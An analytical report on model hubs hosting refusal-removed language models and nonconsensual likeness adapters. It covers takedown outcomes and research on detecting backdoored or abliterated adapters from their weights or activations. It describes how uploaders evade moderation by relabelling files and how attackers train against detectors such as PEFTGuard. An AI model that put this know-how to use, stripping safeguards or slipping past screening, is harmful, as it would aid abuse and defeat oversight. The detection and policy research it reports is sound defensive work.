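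The July case is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate defence and that defenders benefit from a model they can run themselves. It does not show that they need a model with its refusals removed, because an ordinary open model was enough for Hugging Face. The case would support hosting safety-removed models more strongly if the ordinary model had also refused. That could happen in other investigations, especially if developers train open models to refuse more security requests, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often.

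### The case against hosting

Critics reply that hubs let people use altered models without the skill, equipment or persistence needed to remove refusals themselves. About a thousand accounts produced the models that 10a Labs counted, while recorded downloads run to tens of millions. Even allowing for automated and repeat downloads, many more people evidently obtain these models than make them.

Bouchaud and Semenzin criticize Hugging Face for doing too little to moderate the image apps it hosts, which are cheap and require no technical expertise. They do not object to AI-generated pornography as such, and they say they are not accusing the company of being the source of the tools. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?* argues that the hub's rules already forbid the worst models it hosts. Transformer found dozens of models with explicit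 file names for making pornographic images of female celebrities. The dispute over uploads like these is about enforcement, since neither research nor user control gives anyone a right to sexual images of another person without consent.

Supporters of hosting often argue that removal is futile because anyone can recreate the model. This is largely true for a small language model that a free tool can alter automatically. But it also weakens their claim that removal would harm research, since a laboratory can recreate the model more easily than almost anyone else. If alteration is easy, deleting a public copy has little effect on skilled people, whether they are researchers or criminals. It mostly affects people who would not or could not do the work themselves, including would-be fraudsters and harassers, but also novelists and small security teams.

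The weight each side deserves therefore depends on what unskilled users do with these models and whether they would find them elsewhere. Alexandersson warns that strict rules may push people towards less restricted models from anonymous developers in other countries, creating new risks. He also expects platforms to remove lawful material to avoid enormous fines. Both outcomes are plausible, and the risk of removing lawful material is especially high when rules are as vague as those on adapters. But an obscure site is harder to find than a page on the largest hub, and some people will not look for one.

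The case for hosting differs between the two main types of upload. An adapter made for sexual images of a named person has an identifiable victim and almost no lawful use without that person's consent, so a hub loses little by deleting it. A general language model without refusals has many lawful uses and no particular victim, and it is more dangerous when the base model is more capable. A hub could reasonably leave a weak model online but gate access to a version of GLM-5.3, which can build working browser exploits. It would have to gate every repackaged copy too, or people would download an ungated one instead.

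## What happened after takedowns

When a hub deletes a model, copies often survive on other sites, under other accounts or on users' own computers. Deletion may still reduce the number of people who use the model, but nobody has published the figures on downloads or generated images that would show this. The fullest record comes from Civitai, which removed all its models of real people in May 2025. There is much less evidence from two cases at Hugging Face, where a large collection of repackaged language models disappeared in 2026 and the company later took down a model advertised for cyberattacks.

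### Civitai removes real people

On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It left models of real people online but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money on them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from card payment companies.

Despite Civitai's concessions, its payment processor cut it off. From 23 May, users could no longer start memberships or buy the site currency used to generate images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

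Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, "regardless of context or rating". The rule covered celebrities, private individuals and fan art of film characters who look like their actors. Civitai said that continuing talks with new payment companies depended on the removal, and that it had to finish within the week. It also cited the US Take It Down Act, signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. Neither law required a hub to delete portraits of clothed people, so the payment companies' terms probably better explain why the ban was so broad.

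Users had started an archiving project on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when the pressure on Civitai became public. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reports that the group had over 100 members, but that Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than they expected. One member wrote that "many thousands" could no longer be backed up. In a Telegram channel for making NCII, a prolific creator complained that losing the models "really affect[s] me". One complaint from the first few days is weak evidence of long-term effects, but it suggests that the ban disrupted at least some of the people it was meant to stop.

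By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where members of the archiving effort had reuploaded them. That is about 15% of the roughly 34,000 likeness models that Civitai hosted around the end of 2024. The share that still exists anywhere must be higher, because the original makers could keep their own files, and Wagner and Cetinic note that earlier downloads may still circulate through private channels. If the archivists saved the most popular models first, the 5,000 could account for much more than 15% of past use.

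Many of Civitai's users and model makers moved their models to Tensor.Art, a competing site for sharing models and generating images, before it came under the same pressure (404 Media, 2025). In July Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, the makers of these models were running out of easy places to host them. Hugging Face did not introduce a similar ban.

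### How Hugging Face handled the re-uploads

More than a week after 404 Media's report, the news site Transformer found that the re-uploaded models were still on Hugging Face, including one intended to generate sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Transformer sent the company links to every model it had reviewed. By 24 July 2025 Hugging Face had deleted some of them, but it had not banned the few accounts behind most of the uploads, and a brief further search found many more models from the same accounts. A spokeswoman said the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report what they found. She did not answer when asked whether the company was looking for such models itself.

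Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, from June 2026, reports that most of the accounts still existed a year later, although some or all of their content was gone. The model of the teenage-looking actress was no longer available. But the hub still hosted many adapters for making pornographic images of famous women, and one user had posted more than a dozen aimed at political figures and commentators.

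Nobody seems to have recounted the 5,000 models, so the number still online in 2026 is unknown. Transformer's check shows that Hugging Face deleted more than the links it received in the first week, because whole accounts had since lost their content, but that the company had still not cleared out this type of adapter after a year of press attention.

### An archive that stores its files elsewhere

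Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, followed image models across eight hubs up to May 2026. They counted 23,947 models whose makers advertise them for uses that at least one major hub restricts, mostly sexual content and copyrighted characters. One of the eight hubs, an archive site with no published content rules, added a large number of Civitai models on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule changes. These make up almost half of the models in the study that date from that month.

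This looks more like bulk copying than the sudden migration that Wang and colleagues describe. The archive site is an index that takes its listings from other hubs, and thousands of separate model makers would be unlikely to move on the same day. Of the 8,318 models that the study found on the archive site, only 997 (12%) had since disappeared from Civitai. Somebody made the copies before most of the deletions, in case the originals were removed.

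The archive site keeps descriptions and links, while many of the files sit on ordinary hubs. Visitors see a normal page with a working download link. Links for 2,099 of the site's models lead to Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues found 3,820 files in 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. Two of those repositories held the same 9,982 files. About 62% of the repositories had no model card and another 18% had an empty one, so a moderator searching Hugging Face's descriptions would miss most of them.

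Hugging Face could therefore break many of the archive's links by acting against a few hundred accounts, but it would first have to recognise the files without a description.

### The repackager that disappeared

The second-largest repackager of safety-removed language models disappeared from Hugging Face sometime after early March 2026. It had published 936 copies, about 11% of those that 10a Labs counted. 10a Labs reports that the account's profile and models are gone, but does not say who removed them or why. Hugging Face may have closed the account, or its owner may have deleted it, so the disappearance may not be a result of moderation.

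10a Labs treats the case as evidence that takedowns don't reduce supply. It writes that the 936 copies "continue to persist as downstream copies across the ecosystem". This seems to conflict with its table of repackagers, which lists the account's models as removed. 10a Labs may mean that other people had copied the files or made their own versions of the same originals. Either is plausible, but its data stop in early March, before the account disappeared, and the researchers report no later search.

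Their figures do support a weaker claim. Other accounts had published the remaining 7,228 copies, and as long as an original stays online, anyone with suitable equipment can convert it again. The largest repackager also takes requests. However, the copies are spread unevenly. Outside one popular producer's work, originals average fewer than two copies each, so some must have had only one or none. If the vanished account made the only copy of a model, people without the equipment to convert it lost the version that ran on their computers.

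10a Labs could test its claim with the records it already has. For each of the 936 copies, it could look up the original and check whether another compressed version is available on Hugging Face or in Ollama's registry. It could then compare download counts for those other versions from before and after the account disappeared to see whether the account's users had switched to them.

### One cyber model removed, others left online

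In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that can build working browser exploits. The uploader had removed the model's refusals and put offensive cyber use in its name. Stokel-Walker reports that the same uploader still had several other models on the hub in November, one of them updated within the previous few days. They included another version of GLM-5.3 without its usual refusals, and users could download it after accepting conditions. The uploader claimed this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

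The deleted model's name made it easy for Hugging Face to apply its ban on content designed for attacks. If the company enforces that rule based on how models are labeled, an uploader can keep a model online by calling it "unrestricted" and leaving out its purpose. The deleted model and the one still online have the same base model and maker, so they may be equally useful to an attacker, but nobody has published a comparison of the two.

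The label alone can't explain the removal, because Hugging Face left equally explicit models online. One was another GLM-5.3 derivative described as built for offensive cybersecurity, whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware and programs that record a victim's typing. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and kept the others. Perhaps somebody had reported only the first model. That would fit how Hugging Face handled the celebrity adapters, where deletions came after it received a list of links.

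If moderators delete models because of honest labels and descriptions, uploaders will write less. Moderators and most counts of safety-removed models rely on what uploaders write, so harmful models will become harder to find, both for people who want to remove them and for people who want to use them.

The developer of the free abliteration tool told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine". On that view, a hub can fairly judge a model only by its stated purpose. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but saw a difference between doing that and offering the result to everyone. His argument gives a hub reason to delete a model even when copies will survive, as long as deletion means fewer people find it.

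### Moved files or smaller audiences

In the Civitai case, thousands of banned models reappeared within two months, and a public search tool let people find the archived copies on Hugging Face. Some users don't need to download a file. Wang and colleagues found two companies that run 3,930 of the models in their study as online services, and 1,517 of those models matched listings on the archive site. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 1,517 had been banned anywhere.

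The ban probably also made likeness adapters harder to use. On Civitai, each adapter had a page with sample pictures and tags, and users could generate images on the site itself. On Hugging Face, many of the archived files are in long folders with no description. Maiberg had seen members of NCII communities share links to Civitai pages, and the removal broke those links. A regular member of such a group could ask for a new link, but someone with only a passing interest in making a fake nude of a celebrity might give up.

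Losing the on-site generator probably mattered less for intimate images. Civitai already prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so people who wanted them combined adapters on their own computers or on rented machines. After the ban they could still use those tools, but they lost their main catalogue. People who had used the generator for ordinary portraits lost both the catalogue and the generator.

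It's unclear from the available numbers how large the effect was. New models on Civitai in the *Monet* study fell only from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May, but this doesn't show that the new rules did nothing. The largest category in the study is sexualised posing, which Civitai's rules still allow, and the ban on real people came too late in May to affect most of that month's uploads. The researchers also collected their data long afterwards, so models that Civitai had deleted in the meantime would be missing from both months.

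The study found 935 models of real people across all eight hubs, compared with about 34,000 on Civitai alone before the ban. This difference does not establish a 97% fall, because Wang and colleagues searched for words taken from the hubs' policies. They would have missed many adapters labelled only with an actress's name, as well as files in repositories without a description. The low count could equally reflect a sharp drop in openly advertised likeness models on the main hubs or a search that was poor at finding them.

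The download figures also don't show the effect of takedowns, because none covers the same models before and after a removal. The total that Hawkins and colleagues recorded for Civitai's celebrity models dates from before the ban, and no one has published a matching figure for the copies. In the *Monet* study, models on the archive site average 23,023 downloads, those on Civitai 1,549 and those on Hugging Face 699. This does not establish that the archive has overtaken Civitai. The archive indexes other hubs' models, so its counter may include downloads from the original pages, and a single model with 19 million downloads can raise an average.

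Even complete download data for likeness adapters would be an unreliable guide to abuse, because image editors can now do the same job without an adapter. Few of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin collected involved a recognisable person. Downloads of celebrity adapters could have fallen sharply after May 2025 while the number of people harmed rose.

The ban probably reduced casual use of likeness adapters, since it removed most of them from the one site where they were easy to browse. The evidence is indirect, and it doesn't apply to safety-removed language models, which never depended on a gallery of sample pictures.

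### Why these cases give no success rate

Journalists mostly write about takedowns that failed, because successful ones leave nothing to find. Hugging Face's routine removals rarely make the news. If a hub deleted 1,000 models and 50 of them reappeared, a reporter searching for banned models would find those 50. The story would be accurate, but readers could not tell from it that 95% of the deletions had worked.

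A company may also act faster on a list of links that a reporter sends shortly before publication than on an ordinary user's complaint. The July 2025 removals therefore don't show what happens when a woman reports an adapter of herself.

The same problem affects the 997 banned models that Wang and colleagues found through the archive site. They make up 12% of the archive's models in the study. The study does not report how many models Civitai deleted, so the share of banned models that survive cannot be calculated from it.

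Hugging Face could supply some of the missing numbers. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how many hosted tools it had identified as capable of producing NCII and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. She requested answers by 20 August 2026. Those totals would show how much the company removes, but not how much reappears. To measure reappearance, researchers would need a random sample from the company's removal log. They could search other accounts and hubs for the same files after a month and after a year, and compare downloads of any copies with downloads of the original.

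## Detecting harmful adapters from their weights

Many of the files that people moved from Civitai to Hugging Face have no description, but a moderator can still use weight-space screening, which classifies an upload from its weights alone. This doesn't require running the model, so it takes little compute and never produces an illegal picture. In controlled tests, weight-space detectors identify the subject of an image adapter very reliably and find simple backdoors in language-model adapters. There is much less evidence that they can detect adapters that remove a model's refusals, and they often fail on adapters made with an unfamiliar training method.

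### Singular value decomposition

Most of these detectors use singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into separate patterns. Each pattern has an input direction, which determines what activates it, and an output direction, also called the left direction, which it adds to the model's internal state. The pattern's singular value measures its strength.

Take an update with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). If the model multiplies it by an input (x, y), the result is (3x, 4x), whatever y is. The update therefore reacts only to the first input number and always pushes the output along the arrow (3, 4). That arrow has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing it by its length gives the left direction, (0.6, 0.8), and the singular value is 5:

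ΔW = 5 × (0.6, 0.8)ᵀ × (1, 0)

The small T means the first pair is a column. Multiplying the whole update by 4 changes its rows to (12, 0) and (16, 0) and its singular value to 20, but the left direction is still (0.6, 0.8). A detector that uses only directions therefore gives the same result however strong the uploader makes the adapter.

Real updates contain several patterns. Suppose one adapter has singular values (9, 1) and another has (5, 5). Both pairs add up to 10, but the strongest pattern has 90% of the total in the first adapter and only 50% in the second. This share is the concentration. Entropy measures how evenly the total is spread over all the patterns:

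H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is each pattern's share of the total. The entropy is about 0.33 for (9, 1) and 0.69 for (5, 5), the maximum for two patterns. An adapter that has learned one narrow thing often has high concentration and low entropy.

Concentration also affects how stable the leading direction is. Africa and colleagues prove a limit on how far it can turn when the weights change. If g is the gap between the two largest singular values and the change has size ε < g, the sine of the angle it turns is at most ε/(g − ε). For singular values (9, 1), the gap is 8, so a change of size 1 can turn the leading direction by at most about 8 degrees. For (5, 5), the gap is zero, so no single direction leads.

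An adapter file stores the thin matrices B and A rather than their product, and many different pairs give the same product. The column (3, 4) times the row (1, 0) and the column (6, 8) times the row (0.5, 0) both give the update above. A program that compared the stored numbers would treat these as two different adapters. Singular value decomposition avoids the problem because it depends only on the product. It is also fast, because a program can compute the patterns of a rank-16 update from a 16 by 16 matrix instead of one with millions of entries. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) measured 0.8 milliseconds per update for this shortcut, compared with 73 for the direct calculation.

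### The UK AI Security Institute's detector

In July 2026, Africa and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published a detector intended for adapters that produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They used harmless stand-ins rather than adapters trained on such material. The most important stand-ins were adapters trained on synthetic faces of different apparent ages, because a CSAM detector has to recognise that an adapter produces images of children.

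The detector takes the leading left singular vector of the adapter's update in each layer through which the text prompt influences the picture. It joins these vectors into one list, which has 12,480 numbers for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. A simple classifier then learns to predict an adapter's subject from its list.

Africa and colleagues chose the left direction because it represents what the adapter adds to the picture, while the input direction represents the cue that triggers it. An uploader can choose a different trigger word, but the adapter must still add the same subject. Their results support the choice: on the same adapters, left directions gave an AUROC of 0.979 and input directions 0.822. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random item of the kind it is looking for above a random item of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

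On 300 face adapters, the detector distinguished children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. On 957 adapters covering seven kinds of subject, including faces, birds, landscapes and textures, it scored 0.976. Gaussian probing, a method that runs the model, scored a similar 0.986 on most of the same adapters.

The researchers varied the training settings at random so that the detector could not rely on them. When they tried to predict an adapter's rank or learning rate from the same directions, they did no better than chance. It was harder to rule out that the detector recognised the source of the training images, because each of the seven subjects had its own image collections. They tested this with birds, which appeared in two collections. A detector trained on bird adapters from one collection recognised those from the other with an AUROC of 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection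 it was trained on, compared with 0.957 when it was trained on both. Part of the 0.976 therefore probably reflects the collection rather than the subject. The age result doesn't have this problem, because all the faces came from one dataset.

A hub also needs to know how often the detector would raise a false alarm. Africa and colleagues ran the age detector on 627 adapters unrelated to age. It divides its confidence among child, youth and adult, so a detector with no information would give each about 33%. Its top answer averaged 36.7% and never exceeded 70%, the researchers' threshold for a confident answer. It also made no confident errors on 100 adapters of people without age labels.

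These results suggest that the detector would rarely mistake a landscape adapter for one depicting children. Lawful adapters that do depict children, such as one a parent makes from family photographs, are harder for a hub to deal with. An age detector should flag these, so a moderator could conclude from a flag that an adapter probably depicts a child, but not that it produces abuse images.

Some adapters are trained on pictures of both adults and children. The researchers trained 270 of these, with between 10% and 90% child pictures, and the detector's confidence in "child" rose steadily with that share. It passed the midpoint only when children made up about 55% of the pictures. A hub that set its threshold at the midpoint would miss many mixed adapters trained mostly on pictures of adults. A lower threshold would catch more of them but raise more false alarms.

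### Robustness and limits

Africa and colleagues also altered the weights of the age adapters to see whether the detector still recognised them. The unaltered adapters scored 0.992. Random noise as large as the weights reduced this to 0.985, and noise twice as large reduced it to 0.971. Making the adapters four times stronger or weaker had no effect, and neither did storing the weights with 8 bits each. Storing them with 4 bits reduced the score to 0.990, so ordinary compression would not hide an adapter from this detector.

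The next test used 60 adapters that had each learned a particular age but looked harmless without a trigger word. The detector recognised their ages with an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 1.00 for 60 matching adapters that needed no trigger word. The paper compares the 0.83 with a "chance floor" of 0.33, which is the probability of guessing the right one of three ages, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The result for children, 0.96, is strong, but the 0.68 for youths is much closer to chance than the paper's comparison implies.

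The researchers withheld the details of two other evasion techniques that they found moderately effective. This is a reasonable precaution, since publishing the details would help people evade the detector, but it means the published robustness figures mostly describe changes that the detector withstood. A hub that wanted to rely on the detector would have to ask for the unpublished results or run its own tests.

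The detector's most important limit is that nobody has reported testing it on an adapter that produces CSAM. Such an adapter combines children with sexual content, and its leading direction might reflect the sexual content more than the age. Each stand-in also taught only one subject, while real adapters may teach several. The detector does not read the text encoder, the part of an image generator that interprets the prompt, so it would miss an adapter that changed only that part. About half of the adapters with detailed training records change the text encoder, but most of those probably change other layers too.

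Each base model needs its own detector. This seems manageable for the main families, since detectors for two newer image generators, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell, recognised age with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.978. Training a detector also takes few examples. The Stable Diffusion 1.5 detector scored about 0.87 with three adapters per subject and came close to its best result with 80.

### Removed refusals in language-model adapters

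A face adapter adds a subject to its base model, while a safety-removing adapter changes how a language model responds to a whole class of requests. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) comes closest to testing whether such a change is visible in an adapter's weights. Paul made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

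Ten of the adapters were harmless and came from ordinary fine-tuning on answers that people had approved. Paul made another 14 by direct preference optimisation with the preferences reversed, training eight to prefer harmful answers and six to prefer unhelpful ones. Paul made ten more by "steering", which involved calculating a direction from the model's internal activity and writing it into the adapter without any training. The other four came from a pilot study.

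For each adapter, Paul measured the size, concentration and entropy of the updates, and how closely their leading directions matched those of an average harmless adapter. A simple classifier then distinguished harmless adapters from altered ones with an AUROC of 1.00. But the harmless adapters were trained by a different method, so the classifier could have scored perfectly by recognising the method, without learning anything about harm.

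The comparison between harmful and unhelpful preferences is fairer, because both groups of adapters were trained with the same method and settings. The classifier separated them perfectly too, but Paul tested it on only five adapters. If three were of one type and two of the other, random scores would put them in perfect order one time in ten. Stronger support comes from a second analysis, in which Paul looked for the main way the preference-trained adapters differed from one another, without using their labels. This difference alone separated the two groups completely. The size of the updates did not distinguish the groups, because it grew with the length of training in the same way for both.

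Even so, the adapters within each group seem to have started from the same random values and differed mainly in how long Paul trained them, so they may resemble one another far more than adapters from unconnected uploaders would. Perfect separation within one training method is therefore good evidence that the purpose of training detectably changes the weights, but weak evidence that a detector would work on adapters made by other people.

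Paul also gave the adapted models 330 harmful requests. Those trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 26.6% on average, and the harmless ones with 11.2%. Across 24 adapters, the correlation between the classifier's score and the compliance rate was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the adapters in the same order. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly shows that the harmless group complied less than the others, not that the score can separate slightly dangerous adapters from very dangerous ones. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored close to 1, although they complied with only 15.3% of the requests.

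These adapters are also mild examples of safety removal compared with the altered models in Sokhansanj's test, which complied with 80% of requests. The two tests used different requests and graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Stronger changes might be easier to detect, or people might make them in ways that look quite different.

### What an AUROC of 0.00 means

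Paul next applied a classifier trained on preference-trained adapters to the steering adapters, and the AUROC fell to 0.00. A detector with no information would score about 0.5, because it would rank a harmful adapter above a harmless one about half the time. A score of 0.00 means the classifier ranked every harmful adapter below every harmless one. It could do this only if it had found a real difference between the two groups and attached the wrong label to it, so reversing its answers would give a perfect score.

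A hub couldn't reverse the scores only where needed, because it would first have to know how the uploader had made each adapter. If it reversed every score, it would misclassify the preference-trained adapters instead. A detector that fails this way is worse than a useless one, because it confidently rates as safe the files that moderators most need to check.

However, the result may be weak evidence about working adapters. Every steering adapter that Paul tested stopped the model from producing coherent text. An automatic safety classifier marked the repeated words as unsafe, but GPT-4o checked 300 of the answers and found none harmful. A broken adapter's weights may look unusual just because it is broken. Paul also explains the 0.00 by saying that every steering adapter scored below every preference-trained one, which leaves it unclear how the steering adapters ranked against the harmless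 ones.

### Abliterated full models

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested 94 publicly shared models, of which 57 had their refusals removed and 37 were harmless modifications of the same families. Hurtado subtracted each model's weights from those of its base model and measured how concentrated the difference was in the middle layers.

This should work for the simplest form of abliteration, because removing one direction leaves a single dominant pattern in the difference, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually spreads changes over more patterns. The measure reached an AUROC of 0.90. At a fixed threshold, it caught 90% of the altered models and wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Hurtado raised the AUROC to 0.95 by also running the models and measuring their internal responses.

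A high concentration score shows that someone made a narrow edit, but not what the edit was for. Hurtado retrained an abliterated model until it refused all the harmful test requests, and its concentration score was still the maximum of 1.0. The weight measure therefore can't distinguish a model made safer from one made less safe. None of the 37 harmless models had strengthened refusals, so the false positive rate (the share of harmless models that the detector wrongly flags) would be higher on a hub that hosts many models with strengthened refusals.

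The method also needs an authentic copy of the base model. A hub that relies on the uploader to name the base may compare the model with the wrong one, so Hurtado recommends using copies signed by the original developer. Someone who knows how the detector works and controls the training can defeat the detector, as Hurtado showed with one small model. The harmless models in the test included no compressed copies, which are common on hubs.

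An adapter would be easier to check in one respect, because the file already contains its difference from the base model. But the threshold would need recalibrating. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 patterns per matrix, so even a harmless one may look concentrated compared with a fully fine-tuned model.

### Detecting backdoors

Researchers have done much more work on detecting backdoors in language-model adapters than on detecting removed refusals. The forerunner of the current methods is PEFTGuard. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,300 adapters that they had trained for the purpose. It rebuilds each adapter's full weight updates and passes them to a neural network trained to distinguish harmless adapters from backdoored ones. In most tests it made no errors or almost none, and it reached 97% accuracy after training on only 100 adapters.

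In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) replaced the neural network with 20 statistics per adapter. They took four matrices from one late layer and calculated five numbers for each: the largest singular value, the overall size of the update, its concentration, its entropy and its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. They expected a backdoor to stand out because a rule such as "when this word appears, give that answer" is simple enough to fit into one strong pattern.

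Separate detectors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion weights were each trained on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector then correctly classified another 50 adapters of each type. Each model family needed its own detector partly because the most informative statistic differed: kurtosis for Llama, concentration for Qwen and entropy for Gemma.

The detector flagged none of the 50 harmless adapters, but a sample this small can't rule out a substantial error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless adapters would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of 50. The test was also fairly easy. The researchers made all the adapters themselves, used the same two triggers in training and testing, and assumed that attackers would not try to avoid detection. They describe robustness to attackers who do try to avoid it as an open problem.

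Sun and colleagues tested attackers who could train their own copy of PEFTGuard. Some made every backdoored adapter pass as harmless, though the backdoor then worked only about 46% of the time instead of almost always. The adapter's ordinary accuracy barely changed. Sun and colleagues consider the weaker backdoor a substantial drawback for the attacker, but a backdoor that works nearly half the time could still be useful to someone who can try more than once.

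### Why backdoors and removed refusals differ

A detector's perfect score on backdoors is weak evidence that it can find removed refusals. A backdoor can be one narrow rule, whereas removing refusals changes the model's response to thousands of different requests. There are several methods for removing refusals, and only some are likely to change the weights in a similar way. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, so the weights of a safety-removed adapter may not differ clearly from those of an ordinary one.

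Test prompts will rarely reveal a backdoor in an adapter, so its weights may be the best evidence available. But a few harmful questions will usually reveal whether an adapter has removed a model's refusals. Screening weights for removed refusals therefore mainly saves computing time, and it has to be accurate enough to justify skipping the direct test.

None of these studies tested a detector on safety-removing adapters that people had uploaded for language models. Paul's adapters came from one laboratory experiment, and Hurtado's public examples were full models.

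### Failure on unfamiliar training methods

A hub receives adapters from thousands of people who use different software, settings and base models. A detector that works only on adapters like those in its training set would miss much of what they upload. Paul's result is one sign of this problem, and Sun and colleagues' test of PEFTGuard is another. After training on ordinary LoRA adapters, PEFTGuard worked almost perfectly on adapters made with three related methods. Its AUROC was also 0.00 on adapters made with a fourth, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix during training.

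This is better evidence of reversal than Paul's result, because the test directly compared backdoored adapters with harmless ones and the researchers have not reported that these adapters were broken. The weights contained usable information, since PEFTGuard detected AdaLoRA backdoors without error after Sun and colleagues trained it on AdaLoRA examples.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found a similar problem with changes in model size and rank. A single statistic, the variation in update size across the adapter's matrices, perfectly separated backdoored adapters from harmless ones on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC was only 0.65 on a related model with 7 billion. On the larger model, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did. A detector that ran the model still worked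 on the larger one without adjustment.

| Detector | Trained or calibrated on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | LoRA | Three related methods | At least 99% accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues | LoRA | AdaLoRA | AUROC 0.00 |
| Sun and colleagues | Rank 256 | Ranks from 8 to 2,048 | 96% to 100% accuracy |
| Sun and colleagues | One type of trigger | Another type | 50% to 64% accuracy in 11 of 12 cases |
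| Lelle | Rank 16 | Rank 8 | Caught no backdoors |
| Lelle | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Flagged every harmless adapter |
| Paul | Preference training | Steering | AUROC 0.00 |

Some of these failures are easier to fix because only the detector's threshold was wrong. Lelle's statistic still separated the adapters perfectly at ranks 8 and 32, so a hub can read the rank from the file and use a different threshold for each. Wrong thresholds also partly explain the failures with new triggers. PEFTGuard's accuracy was often 50%, the same as guessing, but its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.99, so it usually ranked the adapters in roughly the right order. Sun and colleagues raised its accuracy on an unfamiliar type of trigger to between 90% and 95% by combining detectors trained on the other three types.

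An unfamiliar training method is harder to handle, because the uploader may not disclose it and it may not be identifiable from the file. Paul suggests a separate detector for each known method, plus a general alarm for adapters that don't resemble those made by any known method. The general alarm might not work well for harmful content, since Africa and colleagues did no better than chance when they tried to find age adapters only by looking for unusual ones.

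### Learned readers of weights

Another approach is to let a larger model learn which features of the weights matter. W2T, published in March 2026, calculates the singular values and directions of every update and feeds them to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer learns to predict facts about the adapter from them. Its performance fell sharply when Han and colleagues gave it the stored matrices B and A instead.

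W2T's accuracy varies widely with what it has to predict. For adapters trained on photographs of faces, it identified features of the training pictures with an AUROC of about 0.90. For language-model adapters trained on texts expressing different emotions, it reached only 0.61. Yet it predicted other language-model adapters' scores on a science exam to within about a third of a percentage point on average. The exam adapters differed mainly in their training settings, which may affect the weights more visibly than the emotional tone of a text does. The low score on emotions suggests that screening for adapters that remove refusals may also be difficult, because the detector again has to recognise what the training text taught the model.

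Han and colleagues did not test merged or combined adapters. They also advise against treating such a tool's output as a definitive judgement of a model's safety. With an AUROC of 0.61, it could at most help decide which adapters to examine first.

A language model can also inspect a summary of another model's weight changes. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a program to summarise a model's weight changes on one page, listing the words they affect most. A language model read the page and a short account of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, then decided whether the fine-tuned model did anything else that mattered for security. The main backdoor made a small programming model write code that contacted the wrong internet address.

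The reader flagged 40 of 47 fully fine-tuned models with this backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones. It correctly described what the backdoor did in all 40 cases, which would give a moderator something specific to check. When, according to the account, the change of address was intentional, the reader flagged only one of the 47. This addresses a weakness of purely statistical detectors, which can't tell a planned change from an unauthorised one. However, Bulut could not show that the language model did better than a short script applying fixed rules to the same page.

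Bulut tested the method on 48 LoRA adapters with backdoors, and the reader flagged none of them from their weights. Bulut also ran the base model and each adapted model on six example tasks and listed the words that the adapter had made more likely. When given this list instead of the weights, the reader flagged 41 of the 48.

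## Detecting harmful adapters by running the model

The most direct way to check a language-model upload is to load it, send it harmful requests and compare its refusals with those of its base model. This usually reveals missing refusals within minutes. The test is unlikely to find a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and a hub can't lawfully test an image adapter by asking it for CSAM. Researchers have tried to address these limits with activation probing, in which they assess an upload from the values computed inside the running model instead of from its output.

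### The plain refusal test

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) reports a refusal test on 14 language models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Each model received 20 harmful requests from a public test set, on subjects such as fraud, malware and harassment. A script searched the first 250 characters of each answer for refusal phrases and classified it as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

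Google's Gemma 2 answered 5% of the requests, and an abliterated version answered all of them. The five altered models in the test answered between 82% and 100%, similar to the 80% average Sokhansanj found with other requests.

A hub also needs the base model's result, because some models refuse very little to begin with. An unaltered Mistral model answered 95% of the requests, so a hub that tested only the upload could accuse someone of removing the model's refusals when they had only trained it on customer-service dialogues. Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 57% in its original form and 93% after abliteration, a difference of about seven requests out of 20. A difference of two or three could come from the choice of requests, so a hub that wants to detect partial removal should use more than 20.

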